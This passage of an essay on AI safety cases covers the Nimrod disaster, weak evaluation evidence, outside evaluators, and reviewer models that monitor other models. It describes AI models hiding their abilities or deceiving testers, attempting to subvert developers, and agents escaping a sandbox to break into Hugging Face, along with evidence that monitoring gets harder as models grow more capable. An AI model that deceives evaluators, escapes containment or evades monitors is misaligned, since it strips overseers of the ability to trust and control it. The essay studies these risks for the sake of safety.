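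The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force. In September 2006, the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been finished only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the safety case should have identified the danger from fuel near a very hot pipe. The people who prepared it had treated the work as a paperwork exercise, because nearly everyone assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway". They had left about 40% of the hazards open.

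The Nimrod shows that a bad safety case can be worse than none, because people stop looking for hazards once it exists. It doesn't show that safety cases usually fail, and the review recommended improving them rather than abolishing them. But an AI developer in a race is probably under more pressure than the Nimrod's engineers, who weren't racing a competitor.

### When the evidence itself is weak

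Even an honest author may lack adequate evidence for a safety case. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that staff who used a long-running model had seen new kinds of failure that existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring before restoring access to a limited group. A safety case that relied on the old evaluations would have been wrong, even if it had been written in good faith.

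The problem gets worse if a model might deliberately mislead its testers. In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model that might be able to hide its abilities in tests or undermine monitoring. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that such a model is deceptive. A trustworthy model would pass their tests 99% of the time, and a deceptive one would pass 95% of the time by imitating it. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls only from 10% to 9.6%. The developers would need a different sort of evidence, such as a way to read the model's internal activity.

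The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praised OpenAI's guidelines but didn't think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is that the approach relies on listing the risks, which is a fair objection to any safety case. The firm's sub-claims don't cover the agent agreeing by email to a supplier's price rise, because nobody thought of it, and no calculation with the other doubts will reveal the omission.

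### Outside challenge and recorded doubts

OpenAI's dissent report is a partial answer to Leveson, because it gives somebody the job of proving the author wrong. But the dissenter works for the same company, and so do the people with a veto. Outsiders have more freedom to disagree. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that a team of six from Apollo will spend four months on four claims:

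- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
- Strong evaluations and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

These could serve directly as sub-claims in a safety case. Apollo will publish its conclusions and list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz thinks the four organisations are good choices but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

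Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose a different remedy, called Assurance 2.0. The writers of a safety case record each doubt as a "defeater", a specific reason why a claim might be false, and must then refute it or change the claim. The firm might record that its clerk may have overlooked mistakes in the 6,000 drafts. To test this, a second person checks 500 of them. Two mistakes would mean an error rate of about 0.4%, eight times the target, and the firm would have to drop the sub-claim about payees. Any doubts that nobody can resolve stay in the document, with an estimate of how much harm they could do. A reader can then see what the firm worried about, which the Nimrod's safety case made difficult.

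Doubts also change after release. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose attaching a confidence score to each claim and reopening the claim if its score drops below a threshold such as 0.95. If the clerk finds a misdirected payment, the firm would reopen the sub-claim about payees and return the agent to drafting until it knew what caused the error. The researchers have so far worked out only the design stage in detail, and they cite a survey finding that keeping safety cases up to date is still largely manual, costly and prone to error. An AI system that changes every few months would need a lot of this updating.

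### Can AI check AI?

People can't review everything that thousands of agents do, so developers increasingly have other models do it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes OpenAI's system. Probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the whole record before deciding whether to call a person. When OpenAI replayed the July attack on Hugging Face through the new system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in response to that attack, so the replay is weak evidence of how well the system would detect a new one.

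There is good reason to hope that a weaker system can supervise a stronger one, because, as Rushby puts it, "checking is much easier than doing." A system that keeps a car in its lane has to find the lane, while the monitor only has to check that there is no obstacle ahead and nothing is coming towards the car. Rushby believes such monitors would surely have prevented three fatal crashes of partly automated cars, but says the approach needs practical investigation.

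His examples work because the safety rule is much simpler than the task. Even then, the monitor has to detect when the rule applies. A rule about when an aircraft's wheels should be down is useless if the monitor can't detect whether the aircraft is landing. For the invoice agent, a reviewer model can easily check that an amount matches a purchase order. It can't check the consultant's bill as easily, because neither model has a record of how long she worked. Finding an omission can also be as hard as doing the work. To confirm that a list of risks is complete, a reviewer more or less has to draw up the list again.

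False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a reviewer model catches 99% of bad payments and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If one of the month's 2,000 payments is bad, the clerk gets about 21 alerts, 20 of them false. One firm can manage that, but a developer that monitors millions of actions a day would need a far lower rate of false alarms, or its staff would start to ignore them. Rushby warns that false alarms can also be dangerous, for instance if a monitor makes a car brake suddenly for no reason.

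The checker may also face a model that is trying to get past it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues found that oversight succeeded less often as the gap between the checker and the model it checked widened. At a gap of 400 points on a chess-style rating scale, they estimated success rates of 52% in debates and 9% to 14% in three other games. According to InfoCom, OpenAI also finds in practice that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, and it wants the requirements for crossing the first capability threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor them.

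A proof checker avoids this problem because it rejects an invalid step however persuasive the argument is. Reviewer models are most useful where no such check exists. The firm could have one read every email between its agent and its suppliers, which no clerk has time to do, and pass anything odd to a person. But it should have the gate enforce the spending limit, so that a persuasive email can't raise it.
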